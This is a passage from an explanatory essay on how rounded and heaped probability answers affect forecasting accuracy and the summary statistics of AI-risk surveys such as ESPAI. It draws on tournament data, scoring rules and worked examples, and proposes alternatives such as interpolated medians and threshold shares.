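On these assumptions, only about one in fourteen answers of "10" comes from someone who would have said 9 or 11 if they had believed it. The assumption that beliefs are evenly spread is wrong in at least one way, since 19 percent of the tournament's forecasts were 0 or 100. Leaving those out raises the 7 percent to about 10 percent.

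Even so, about three quarters of the 10s are within 2.5 points of the respondent's actual belief. These include all the 10s from people who round to the nearest 1 or 5, and half of those from people who round to the nearest 10. The calculation also doesn't measure how much thought went into an answer.

### What forecasters lost by rounding

Finer steps are useful only if people can tell 8 percent from 10. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date.

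The researchers first scored the forecasts as people had given them, using the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

They then divided the scale into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and rescored the forecasts. Seven bins is about the number of standard probability phrases US intelligence analysts use, and it turns every forecast from 0 to 14 percent into about 7 percent. Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and two to just "likely" or "unlikely". The table shows how much worse the scores became on the median question.

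| Group | Median score before rounding | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.162 | 0.2% worse | 3.6% worse | 9.9% worse |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.100 | 2.4% worse | 11.0% worse | 30.1% worse |
| Superforecasters | 0.032 | 10.2% worse | 54.7% worse | 141.7% worse |

The superforecasters' losses look large partly because they are percentages of scores that were already very good. Ten percent of 0.032 is only about 0.003. But for untrained people working alone, the median loss from rounding to seven bins was too small to distinguish from zero, so their finer distinctions added almost no accuracy.

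For participants as a whole, the losses from rounding did not come mainly from forecasts near 0 and 100, where the questions may have been easy. When the researchers rounded only the forecasts nearest the ends, the median score improved by 0.5 percent, although the mean got worse. Superforecasters showed the opposite pattern, with a median loss of 32 percent near the ends and 1 percent around 50. In comments published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman likewise noted that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

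Most estimates of AI catastrophe are in that bottom seventh of the scale. If the tournament's results apply to these estimates, replacing 3% or 11% with 7% would reduce a typical participant's accuracy very little but a superforecaster's a lot.

It's harder to say how finely the best forecasters can distinguish probabilities. Friedman and colleagues found that the average superforecaster could use about 11 bins, each roughly 9 percentage points wide, before more bins made no detectable difference. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting*, as quoted by Econlib (2015), suggests a finer limit, reporting that superforecasters lost accuracy even from rounding to the nearest 5 percent, while regular forecasters lost little from rounding to the nearest 20. The 11 bins are a cautious minimum, because one person's forecasts may be too few to reveal a small loss of accuracy.

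An hour of training in probability helped people make use of finer steps, and so did working in a team. Education and skill with numbers made no detectable difference, and neither did the habit of giving fine numbers once the researchers accounted for each person's accuracy. According to the *Superforecasting* passage, people who forecast in ones are more accurate on average than people who forecast in tens. So a forecast of 13% is a mildly good sign about the forecaster, but it doesn't show that this person can tell 13% from 10%.

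### The price of rounding under two scoring rules

The loss from rounding a single number is easy to calculate if the underlying belief is correct. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives the algebra for squared-error scores. If the true probability is p and you state q, you score (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. Your average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

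If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but states q, their expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the randomness of the event, so no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for stating a number other than p. Someone who believes 7 percent and says 10 adds 0.03², or 0.0009, to an unavoidable 0.0651.

A penalty that small is very hard to detect in practice. In Aldous's simulated tournaments of 100 questions, a perfect forecaster beat someone who missed by 5 points on every question only 73 percent of the time. If a forecaster always said 10 percent when the right figure was 7 percent, the expected gap in scores would take about 1,200 questions to reach twice the typical swing from luck.

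The logarithmic score instead sets the penalty at minus the natural logarithm of the probability you gave to whatever happened. If a catastrophe happens, the penalty is 4.6 for someone who said 1 percent, 5.5 for someone who said 0.4 percent, and infinite for someone who said 0. Averaging the change in penalty over both outcomes gives the expected penalty added by rounding.

| Belief | Stated | Extra cost, Brier | Extra cost, logarithmic |
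|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 10% | 0.0009 | 0.0055 |
| 0.4% | 1% | 0.000036 | 0.0024 |
| 0.4% | 0% | 0.000016 | infinite |

Someone who believes the probability is 0.4 percent gets a better expected Brier score by saying 0 than by saying 1 percent, because 0 is closer. Under the logarithmic score, saying 0 is the worst possible mistake, because it rules out something the speaker thinks could happen. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a logarithmic score partly for this reason. The penalty is so severe that Friedman and colleagues had to change every 0 to 1 percent, and every 100 to 99, before they could apply the score.

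The two rules also give different results for the first two rows. Under the Brier score, the penalty for rounding 7% to 10% is 25 times the penalty for rounding 0.4% to 1%, while under the logarithmic score it is only a little over twice as large. The Brier score depends on the gap in percentage points, which is 3 for the first rounding and 0.6 for the second. The logarithmic score depends heavily on the ratio, and 1 is two and a half times 0.4.

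Ratios matter for small probabilities because an expected loss is a probability multiplied by a harm. If the harm is the death of 8 billion people, rounding a 0.4 percent risk up to 1 percent multiplies the expected deaths by 2.5, from 32 million to 80 million. Rounding 7 percent up to 10 percent adds more expected deaths, raising the total from 560 million to 800 million, but multiplies it by only about 1.4.

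Rounding an AI risk of 0.4 percent up to 1 percent affects every decision based on expected deaths. A programme that cut the risk by a tenth would save 3.2 million lives in expectation at 0.4 percent, and 8 million at 1 percent. A government that pays a fixed price per life would therefore pay two and a half times as much for the programme if it used the rounded figure. Rounding can also reverse a ranking. A pandemic risk of 0.6 percent is larger than an AI risk of 0.4 percent, but looks smaller once the AI risk is rounded to 1 percent.

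Between 5 and 50 percent, the usual round figures are less crude than they look, because each is 2 or 2.5 times the one before. They distort most near zero, where someone who believes 0.01 percent but won't say 0 may say 1, a hundred times their actual estimate. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent for extinction would have been impossible if everyone had used whole percentages.

### A single event with no comparable cases

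The discussion so far assumes that forecasters know enough about AI catastrophe for a precise probability to be meaningful. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects that assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training and track records are useful in geopolitical forecasting. But an excellent record on elections would be no reason to believe a forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, because the skill may not carry over. They think the same is true of AI catastrophe.

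The tournament data can't settle this, because participants made their forecasts 76 days ahead on average, and Friedman and colleagues say the results don't cover questions several years out. Precision helped about as much on questions with longer time horizons as on those with shorter ones, but even the longest had to resolve before the study ended.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* adds an argument about rare events. It compares two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never states a probability below 1 percent. If they forecast events with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would have the better score.

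Those figures are so large because only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1 percent. A test of only rare events would need far fewer events. If someone gave a probability of 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happened, we could suspect that the figure was too high, because there would be only about a 5 percent chance of that result if the figure were right. But this helps little with AI catastrophe, because there aren't 300 comparable events to ask about.

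The estimates give little sign that forecasters can distinguish finely between probabilities. Even after months of argument in the 2022 persuasion tournament, a quarter of its AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25 percent or less, and a quarter at 12 percent or more. Rounding 8 percent to 10 adds trivial error compared with a nearly fiftyfold difference between careful estimates.

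The usual reply is that decisions require a number anyway. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that rushing a technology and regulating it are both bets on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever has to decide. She adds that survey figures are rough and people shouldn't act on the exact numbers. Friedman and colleagues make a similar point about foreign policy, arguing that it makes no sense to support a risky plan without believing it is likely enough to succeed.

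Others question whether AI catastrophe is uniquely unsuited to probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite the view that all events are unique in some way, depending on what one compares them with. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a direct response to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman (2024) argues that probabilities for unique and rare events are useful in general and can be useful for policy.

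I think the reply about decisions is right, but it proves less than it may seem to.

A choice only shows which side of a threshold someone's estimate is on. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and would remove the risk of a $100 billion disaster. A government that looks only at expected cost should pay if it thinks the risk is above 1 percent and refuse if it thinks the risk is below that. It would pay at either 8 or 10 percent, so it does not need to tell them apart.

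Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that much. They want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, so they don't need a probability estimate to justify them. But they also tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and that advice depends on the risk not being very high. As a reader commented below *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them.

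Another complaint is that one number can't show how much evidence lies behind it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) divides a person's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which together add up to 1. The probability is the first divided by the sum of the first two. An expert whose values are 0.25, 0.75 and 0 gives a probability of 25 percent, and so does one whose values are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, who knows almost nothing. Writing 25.0 instead of 25 wouldn't distinguish the two. Lohn suggests asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against, but concedes that the answers would also be attempts to quantify the unknowable.

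### Figures multiplied from round guesses

Some estimates have decimals because someone calculated them. Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), adds two steps to the four that give 13.5 percent. He put a 40 percent chance on the damage growing until AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and a 95 percent chance on that being an existential catastrophe. The full calculation is

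0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051376.

This is the source of his 5 percent figure. He would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six steps, but said small differences are "in the noise anyway".

In the 5.1376 percent result, the 5 is meaningful, but the digits after the decimal point mean almost nothing. All six inputs are multiples of 5, so suppose that rounding put each one off by up to 2.5 points. The product could then be as low as 3.9 percent if every input were at its lowest, or as high as 6.6 percent if every input were at its highest. Errors in different directions partly cancel, so the typical error from rounding is only about 0.3 points.

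Multiplying probabilities can't add information that the inputs lack, but it can preserve information that a direct guess would lose. Someone who thinks safe systems are harder to build than Carlsmith does, and so raises his first 40 percent to 60, gets 7.7 percent, and a reader can see exactly where the two disagree. If both had picked a round number directly, they might have said 5 and 10, or both said 5.

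Other sources of doubt about the inputs also matter more than rounding. Carlsmith gave a wide range, and even his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022, about a year after he made the report public, he raised his overall figure to above 10 percent.

He also tried a shorter version with three steps, which gives 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or 4.6 percent. He deliberately kept his numbers consistent across versions, so the similar result is not independent confirmation. The number of steps can also bias the answer. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, and even six steps at 90 percent each multiply to only 53 percent. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the steps is false, so the product is a lower bound.

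In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives each uncertain input a range of values instead of a single number. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 percent, and he finds it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3 percent. He warns that averages are misleading when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, because a few high values can dominate the average.

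An expected-loss calculation should include the high values you consider possible in the average. Suppose you think the risk is equally likely to be 0.5 percent or 9.5 percent. Your overall probability of catastrophe is then 5 percent, even though neither possible value is 5. That figure is round and correctly calculated, but you are still very unsure of the risk.

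## How does heaping distort the median of a survey?

When many people in a survey give the same answer, the median can remain unchanged even if opinion shifts a lot, and a small shift can make it jump. ESPAI has examples of both.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. In a heaped survey, the answers around the middle are all the same number, such as 5%, so dozens of those respondents can change their answers without changing the median. The median changes only when the middle of the ranking moves past the end of the heap, and then it jumps more or less straight to the next popular number.

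### Three rounds with the same median

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives other summaries of the same answers, which fell sharply between 2022 and 2023. Anyone who followed only the median would conclude that AI researchers hadn't changed their minds.

| Extremely bad outcome | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
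| Respondents | 559 | 2,704 |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 14% | 9% |
| Gave 10% or more | 48% | 38% |

Chance is a poor explanation for the fall in the last row. The standard error of a share is the typical distance between the share in a random sample and the share in the whole population. For a share p among n people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to 2.1 percentage points for 2022 and 0.9 for 2023. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.3 points. The share fell by about 10 points, more than four times that standard error.

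The median in 2022 was 5 percent, but 48 percent of the 559 respondents answered 10 percent or more. If about a dozen of those who wrote 5 had written 10 instead, the median would have doubled to 10 percent.

In 2023 the median was not close to moving off 5, with 42.2 percent of respondents answering below 5 and 37.8 percent answering 10 or more. For the median to reach 10, another 12.2 percent of respondents, or about 330 people, would have had to raise their answers to 10 or more. For it to drop below 5, 7.8 percent, or about 210 people, would have had to lower theirs to below 5. Between the two rounds, the middle respondent's position shifted through much of the heap at 5, but the published median stayed the same.

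A change in answers large enough to shift the median might barely affect the mean. If those 330 people had all switched from 5 to 10, the median would have doubled, while the mean would have risen only from 9 to 9.6.

The median would sometimes stay at 5 percent even without heaping. It doesn't depend on how far the high answers are from the middle, so it wouldn't change if everyone who answered 20 percent had answered 80 percent. But without heaping, a fall of ten percentage points in the share of people answering 10 percent or more would normally lower the median.

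Researchers may not have become less worried between 2022 and 2023. The mean answers to the two extinction questions that ESPAI asked in both years hardly changed, going from 15.7 to 16.2 percent in the general version and from 20.5 to 19.4 percent in the version about losing control of AI. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists changes to the order and flow of the questions, which may have affected the answers. In 2022, 73 percent of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95 percent in 2023. AI Impacts also invited authors from four more venues in 2023, but this probably mattered little, since authors from the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample. Whatever the cause, someone who saw only the median wouldn't know that the answers had changed.

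The heap at 5 percent makes the median less sensitive to missing respondents, which Katja Grace uses to defend the survey in AI Impacts' FAQ. Suppose the least worried 5 percent of respondents had dropped out before the extinction questions in 2023, and the least worried 5 percent of the rest had skipped them. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5 percent, the same as the reported median. She is right that missing people can't easily have inflated the median. But the heap will also keep the median at 5 percent when opinions really change by a similar amount.

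The same caution applies to other ESPAI results. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the answers about a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development, as "remarkably stable since 2016". The evidence is mostly that medians such as 20, 80 and 10 percent did not change across all three rounds. Identical medians at round numbers are weak evidence that respondents kept the same views, although they may well have.

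One of those questions had people choose a range instead of typing a number, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the share who picked each range. Between 2016 and 2022, the share who thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was "likely" to be correct rose from 17 to 26 percent, and the share who chose "quite likely" fell from 12 to 7 percent. The median answer was "about even chance" in both years.

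### A median that doubled

In 2023 the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent in the general version of the question and 10 percent in the loss-of-control version. The second median is double the first, but the answers behind them differ much less than that.

| Version | Respondents | Gave 10% or more | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 47% ± 1.4 | 5% | 16.2% ± 0.6 |
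| Loss of control | 661 | 51.4% ± 1.9 | 10% | 19.4% ± 1.0 |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 41.2% ± 1.9 | 5% | 14.4% ± 0.9 |

Each ± is one standard error, in percentage points. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread) divided by the square root of the number of people.

The doubling depends on the 4.4-point difference between 47 and 51.4 percent, which has a standard error of 2.4 points and is therefore about 1.8 standard errors wide. Researchers usually want about two standard errors before they treat a difference as real, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6 percent of the time. Ten of the 661 people in the loss-of-control group could have lowered the median below 10 by answering 5 instead.

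The general and 100-year versions have the same median, even though their shares differ by 5.8 points, or about 2.5 standard errors. The smaller difference, which is less well established, doubles the median.

Suppose the wording made no difference, and 48.5 percent of AI researchers (the share in the general and loss-of-control groups combined) would answer at least 10 percent to either version. Two random groups of the same sizes would still have one median at 10 percent and the other below it about three times in ten.

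The wording probably made some difference. The means, 19.4% and 16.2%, are 3.2 points apart, which is 2.7 standard errors, and the 2022 round had a similar gap with much smaller groups. But the higher mean is only about a fifth larger than the lower one.

Grace (2022) suspected something like this in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, when the medians of 5% and 10% first appeared. She found it odd that the narrower question had the higher median, and suggested that this might only be because different people answered the two questions and "the median is quite near the divide between 5% and 10%". The AI Impacts results page also lists noise as a possible cause, along with the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to judge a specific story as more likely than the general category that contains it.

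Occasionally a median falls between two heaps. Among respondents in 2023 who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction was 9 percent. Few people write 9, so almost exactly half the group must have answered 10 or more. The median would have been 10 if a few more people had answered 10, and it might have been 5 if slightly fewer had.

### "At least 10" and "more than 10"

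Because many people answer exactly 10 percent, the share who gave "at least 10 percent" can be much larger than the share who gave "more than 10 percent". The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* used both descriptions for the same extinction figures, and the October 2025 journal version did not correct this. Only "at least" can be right for the loss-of-control version of the question.

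The published figures imply that at most half of the 661 respondents answered more than 10 percent. The middle half of the answers spans 29 points. If that range is 1 to 30 percent, at least a quarter of respondents answered 30 percent or more, so the share above 10 percent is between about 25 and 50 percent. If the share is near 25 percent, saying that "more than half gave over 10 percent" roughly doubles it.

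News sites repeated the looser wording anyway. DailyAI reproduced a January 2024 announcement in which AI Impacts wrote that about a third to a half of respondents "give over 10%". IFLScience quoted the sentence with "greater than 10 percent" and called the 5 percent median a mean. The mean for extinction within 100 years was 14.4 percent, nearly three times as high.

Checking a share against a median can also expose mistakes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports in one table that 71 percent of the people who had thought a lot about AI's social impacts gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10 percent. Another table puts the same group's median at 5 percent, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

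The 71 percent figure is probably the mistake. Combined with the table's 34 percent for people who had thought little about the subject, it implies that about 1,000 respondents answered above 10 percent. Only about 1,020 people in the whole sample answered 10 percent or more. That would leave about 20 such answers among the roughly 970 people who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought, which is hard to believe.

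### Where "half of AI researchers" came from

In 2023, speakers and newspapers spread the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction. The claim came from the 2022 loss-of-control question, where the median answer was 10 percent, so at least half of the respondents had answered 10 percent or more.

Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* describes how public figures repeated the claim it disputes. The technology critic Tristan Harris made it a main argument of a popular talk, and the physicist Max Tegmark used it in *Time*. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, writing in the *New York Times*, cited more than 700 academics. That is roughly how many people took any part of the survey, but only 162 answered the question behind the claim.

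According to Sundin, 81 of the 162 respondents, exactly half, gave 10 percent or more. AI Impacts published the median for this question but no such count, and the two are not quite consistent. With 162 answers, the median is halfway between the 81st and 82nd lowest. If the other 81 people answered below 10 percent, the 81st answer would be below 10, and the 82nd would be 10 provided that anyone answered exactly 10. An 81st answer of 5 would then make the median 7.5.

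A median of exactly 10 would need at least 82 people to answer 10 or more, so the count of 81 is probably slightly too low, unless the 81st person answered 9 and someone rounded a median of 9.5 up to 10. This hardly affects the claim, since 82 out of 162 is 50.6 percent.

The 2022 survey showed each extinction question to a random subset of respondents and had an overall response rate of 17 percent. Sundin's main objection is that only 4 percent of the 4,271 people AI Impacts contacted answered the question, but this mistakenly counts people who never saw the question as having refused to answer it. Asking fewer people makes the result less precise. With 162 respondents, a share of one half has a standard error of 3.9 points, so the share in the population that the sample represents could easily be 43 or 57 percent.

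His other two objections are better. The people who repeated the claim chose the extinction question with the higher median, though the general version had a median of 5%. The "AI researchers" were people who had published at two particular conferences. Harris and Tegmark also mentioned only extinction, while the question included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

The 2023 round supports a milder version of the claim, that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, depending on the question. The share was 51.4 percent with the same wording and four times as many people. With the other three wordings, including the one about extremely bad outcomes, it was 47, 41 and 38 percent.

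"About half" was still a safer summary than "the median researcher says 10 percent". If a handful of the people who wrote 10 in 2022 had written 5, the median would have fallen below 10 and the claim might never have caught on, but about half would still have given at least 10.

### Spreading out the tied answers

An interpolated median avoids most of these jumps. It treats the people in a heap as if their underlying beliefs were spread evenly over an interval, and reads off the point inside that interval where half the sample is below. The formula is

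interpolated median = L + w × (50 − B) / H,

where L is the bottom of the interval, w is its width, B is the percentage of people who answered below the heap, and H is the percentage in the heap.

For an extremely bad outcome in 2023, 42.2 percent of answers were below 5 percent, so B is 42.2. If everyone in the band from 5 to just under 10 percent wrote 5, H is 20.0. If a 5 also stands for any belief from 2.5 to 7.5 percent, the interpolated median is 2.5 + 5 × (50 − 42.2)/20.0, or about 4.5 percent. This estimate depends on both assumptions.

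| A "5" stands for beliefs from | Share who wrote 5 | Interpolated median |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 7.5% | 20% | 4.5% |
| 3 to 7.5% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 4.5 to 5.5% | 20% | 4.9% |
| 5 to 10% | 20% | 7.0% |
| 2.5 to 7.5% | 15% | 5.1% |

The second row fits people who choose the nearest of 1, 5 and 10, and the third fits people who round to the nearest whole percent. The fourth would fit people who write 5 to mean "5 or a bit more". In the last row, a quarter of the people in the band wrote 6, 7, 8 or 9 instead of 5.

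The change in the interpolated median between years matters more than its exact value. In 2022, a quarter of respondents answered 0 and 48 percent answered 10 or more, which leaves at most 27 percent for the heap at 5. With the interval from 2.5 to 7.5, any heap between 15 and 27 percent puts the 2022 interpolated median at about 7. The interpolated median would then have dropped from about 7 to 4.5 in a year, in line with the mean, while the ordinary median stayed at 5.

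Interpolation also shrinks the difference between the extinction questions. Suppose that in each version 20 percent of people wrote 5, that 15 percent wrote 10, and that everyone rounded to the nearest multiple of 5. The medians of 5, 5 and 10 for the 100-year, general and loss-of-control versions become roughly 5.3, 6.8 and 8.0. The last is now less than a fifth higher than the one before it, much like the means. (The heap sizes are guesses, but anyone could replace them with real counts from the public data.)

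An interpolated median assumes that people who answered 5% were rounding from nearby values. If they all meant exactly 5%, spreading their answers over an interval adds error. If some of them used 5% to mean "small but not negligible", the interval has no definite ends. Anyone who publishes an interpolated median should therefore state the interval, and preferably try a second one.

### Error bars around a heap

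A standard error works well for a share, but not for the median of heaped answers. The textbook formula for the standard error of a median is 1/(2f√n), where n is the number of answers and f is their density at the median. If 20 percent of people give exactly the median answer, the density there is infinite and the formula gives a standard error of zero. An analyst can smooth the answers first, but the result then depends on how much they smooth.

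A common shortcut estimates the standard error of the median by multiplying the standard error of the mean by 1.25, which is correct when the answers follow a bell curve. For the general extinction question, another sample would most likely have produced a median of 5 percent again, and occasionally 10. The shortcut gives 5 percent plus or minus 0.8, which wrongly suggests that another sample could easily have produced 4.3 or 5.7.

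Bootstrapping gives a confidence interval for the median without a formula. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the survey answers, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all, and takes its median. After repeating this thousands of times, the analyst uses the range of the middle 95 percent of those medians as the interval.

Heaping can make an interval for the median misleading when it is calculated by resampling. Suppose that nobody answered the extinction questions with 6, 7, 8 or 9, and that many people answered exactly 10. In the loss-of-control group, about 77 percent of the resampled medians would then be 10 and the other 23 percent would be 5. The interval would run from 5 to 10, which wrongly suggests that 7 and 8 are likely values, since no resample could produce them. In the general group, 98.5 percent of the resampled medians would be 5, so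 the interval would run from 5 to 5. The first median would look very uncertain and the second perfectly known, even though the underlying shares have similar standard errors of 1.9 and 1.4 points.

Real intervals show signs of this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* quotes bootstrapped intervals for the medians in the 2022 persuasion tournament, where participants estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100.

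| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10 to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49 to 10.00% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00 to 4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9 to 14.0% |

Several of the end points, such as 0.10, 0.75, 1.00 and 10.00, are numbers people would naturally write, because a resampled median is always either one person's answer or the midpoint between two people's answers. The 10.00 probably marks a heap. The intervals still show that the AI experts' 3 percent is very uncertain, but their exact ends depend partly on which numbers people prefer to write.

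### What rounding does to a mean

Rounding affects a mean much less than a median, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel and each error counts only in proportion to its size. The effect of one heap on the mean is the share of people in it multiplied by their average error. If the 20 percent who wrote 5 believed 4 on average, their rounding raised the mean by 0.2 points. Heaps higher up the scale shift the mean more per person. If 5 percent of people wrote 50 and believed 40 on average, their rounding would raise it by 0.5 points.

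The direction of the overall error is hard to predict. Low beliefs are more common than high ones, so among people who round to 5, more probably believe 3 than 7, and their rounding raises the mean. But someone who uses only 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 will say 20 for anything from 15 to 35, and most of that interval is above 20, so this rounding lowers the mean.

A bigger problem with the mean is that a minority of respondents can dominate it. For the general extinction question, the mean was 16.2 percent, although more than half the respondents gave less than 10. The standard deviation was 23 points, larger than the mean. Some of the high answers are 50s from people who meant "I don't know", and these raise the mean even though they don't reflect much worry.

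Neither the mean nor the median is a neutral choice. Adamczewski faced a similar decision when combining ESPAI's forecasts of *when* AI will be able to do all human work. Using medians instead of means changed the combined forecast a lot, but he had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

### Summaries that change when opinion does

In the hundred invented answers from the discussion of fifty-fifty, 30 people say 1 percent, 25 say 5, 20 say 10, 10 say 20, 12 say 50 and 3 say 90. Suppose six of the people who said 5 say 10 instead.

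| Summary | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Interpolated median | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| Mean | 14.25% | 14.55% |
| Mean of the middle 60 answers | 7.25% | 7.75% |
| Share answering 10% or more | 45% | 51% |

Six people out of a hundred have moved by one step, and only the median doubles.

The fourth row is a trimmed mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest fifths of the answers and averages the rest. Like a median, it resists extreme answers, but it changes gradually as the answers shift. ESPAI's analysts used a test based on trimmed means to check whether forecast dates had changed between 2022 and 2023, and the same method would work for probabilities of catastrophe.

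The share above a threshold is the easiest of these to explain, and its standard error behaves normally. The threshold should lie in a gap between heaps. "More than 7 percent" picks out almost the same people as "at least 10 percent", but if a journalist changes "more than 7" to "at least 7", the share barely changes, because hardly anyone answers exactly 7.

One threshold can miss a change elsewhere on the scale, so it is better to report several. AI Impacts reports that 57.8 percent of all respondents put at least 5 percent on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 48.0 percent of those with at least 20 years in their field. Comparing medians instead would set 5 percent against a lower number, perhaps 2 or 3, which could make the senior researchers seem only half as worried.

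A table of how many people gave each answer would be best. Because of heaping, a dozen rows would probably cover nearly everyone, and readers could calculate whichever summary they prefer. If there is room for only one sentence, the 2023 result could read, "58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5 percent, 38 percent gave it at least 10 percent, and about 10 percent gave it at least 25 percent."

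## Can two people's round figures, or two groups', be compared?

If one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent and another at 20, the second is almost certainly more worried. If one says 5 and the other 10, it is much harder to tell, because people round differently. A "10" can mean anything from 5 to 15 percent from one speaker and only 9.5 to 10.5 from another.

### Equal figures, unequal beliefs

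Here are four invented pairs of people.

| Pair | One person | The other person |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | believes 5.5%, rounds to the nearest 10, says 10% | believes 14.5%, rounds to the nearest 10, says 10% |
| Cat and Dan | believes 7%, rounds to the nearest 5, says 5% | believes 7%, rounds to the nearest 10, says 10% |
| Eve and Fay | believes 7%, rounds to the nearest 5, says 5% | believes 6%, rounds to the nearest 10, says 10% |
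| Gus and Hal | believes 7.4%, rounds to the nearest 5, says 5% | believes 7.6%, rounds to the nearest 5, says 10% |

Ann and Ben give the same figure, although Ben thinks a catastrophe is more than two and a half times as likely as Ann does. Cat and Dan think a catastrophe is equally likely, but Dan's figure is double Cat's. Eve thinks a catastrophe is more likely than Fay does but gives a lower figure. Gus and Hal round in the same way and hold almost the same belief, but they give different figures because their beliefs fall on either side of 7.5%.

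Giustinelli and colleagues call the resulting errors "boundary mistakes" and show how they can mislead a study of behaviour. Suppose two people round to the nearest 25. One believes the chance of living past 75 is 40 percent, while the other believes it is 60 percent and works longer hours as a result. Both say 50, so a researcher concludes that they work different hours because they differ in how much they like leisure. Two others believe 37 and 38 percent and work nearly the same hours, but they say 25 and 50, so expectations appear to hardly affect work. A study of whether worried AI researchers are more likely to move into safety work could go wrong in both ways.

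Two people's round figures can be ranked reliably when the ranges they could have been rounded from don't overlap. If Cat says 5 percent and Dan says 10, Cat's estimate before rounding could be anywhere from 2.5 to 7.5 percent and Dan's anywhere from 5 to 15, so either could be more worried. Scott Aaronson's 2 percent and Elon Musk's 20 are far enough apart that ordinary rounding wouldn't reverse their order, though they may have had different events in mind.

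### Replacing an answer with an interval

In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Manski and Molinari turned their idea of judging each answer by the person's other answers into a procedure. They look for a pattern in a person's answers to many probability questions, then use it to replace each answer with an interval that should contain the underlying belief. Yudan Ying repeated the analysis in a 2017 bachelor's thesis of the same title, which quotes the rules in full.

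| The person's answers to all the questions | What each answer then covers |
|---|---|
| Only 0 and 100 | 50 points either side |
| Only 0, 50 and 100 | 25 points either side |
| Only multiples of 10, including some besides 0, 50 and 100 | 5 points either side |
| Only multiples of 5, including some that aren't multiples of 10 | 2.5 points either side |
| Some answers from 1 to 4 or 96 to 99, otherwise multiples of 5 | exactly that number from 0 to 5 and from 95 to 100, and 2.5 points either side elsewhere |
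| Some other number, such as 7 or 23 | exactly that number |

The intervals stop at 0 and 100, and a skipped question gets the whole range from 0 to 100.

Lena, an invented respondent, answers six questions. She gives machines a 15 percent chance of outperforming people at every task within 10 years, 40 percent within 20 years and 60 percent within 40. She puts an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent, a comparable pandemic at 5 percent, and a record-hot year in the next decade at 90 percent. All six answers are multiples of 5, but 5 and 15 aren't multiples of 10. Under the rules, she therefore counts as rounding to the nearest 5, and her 10 percent for an AI catastrophe is read as a range of 7.5 to 12.5 percent.

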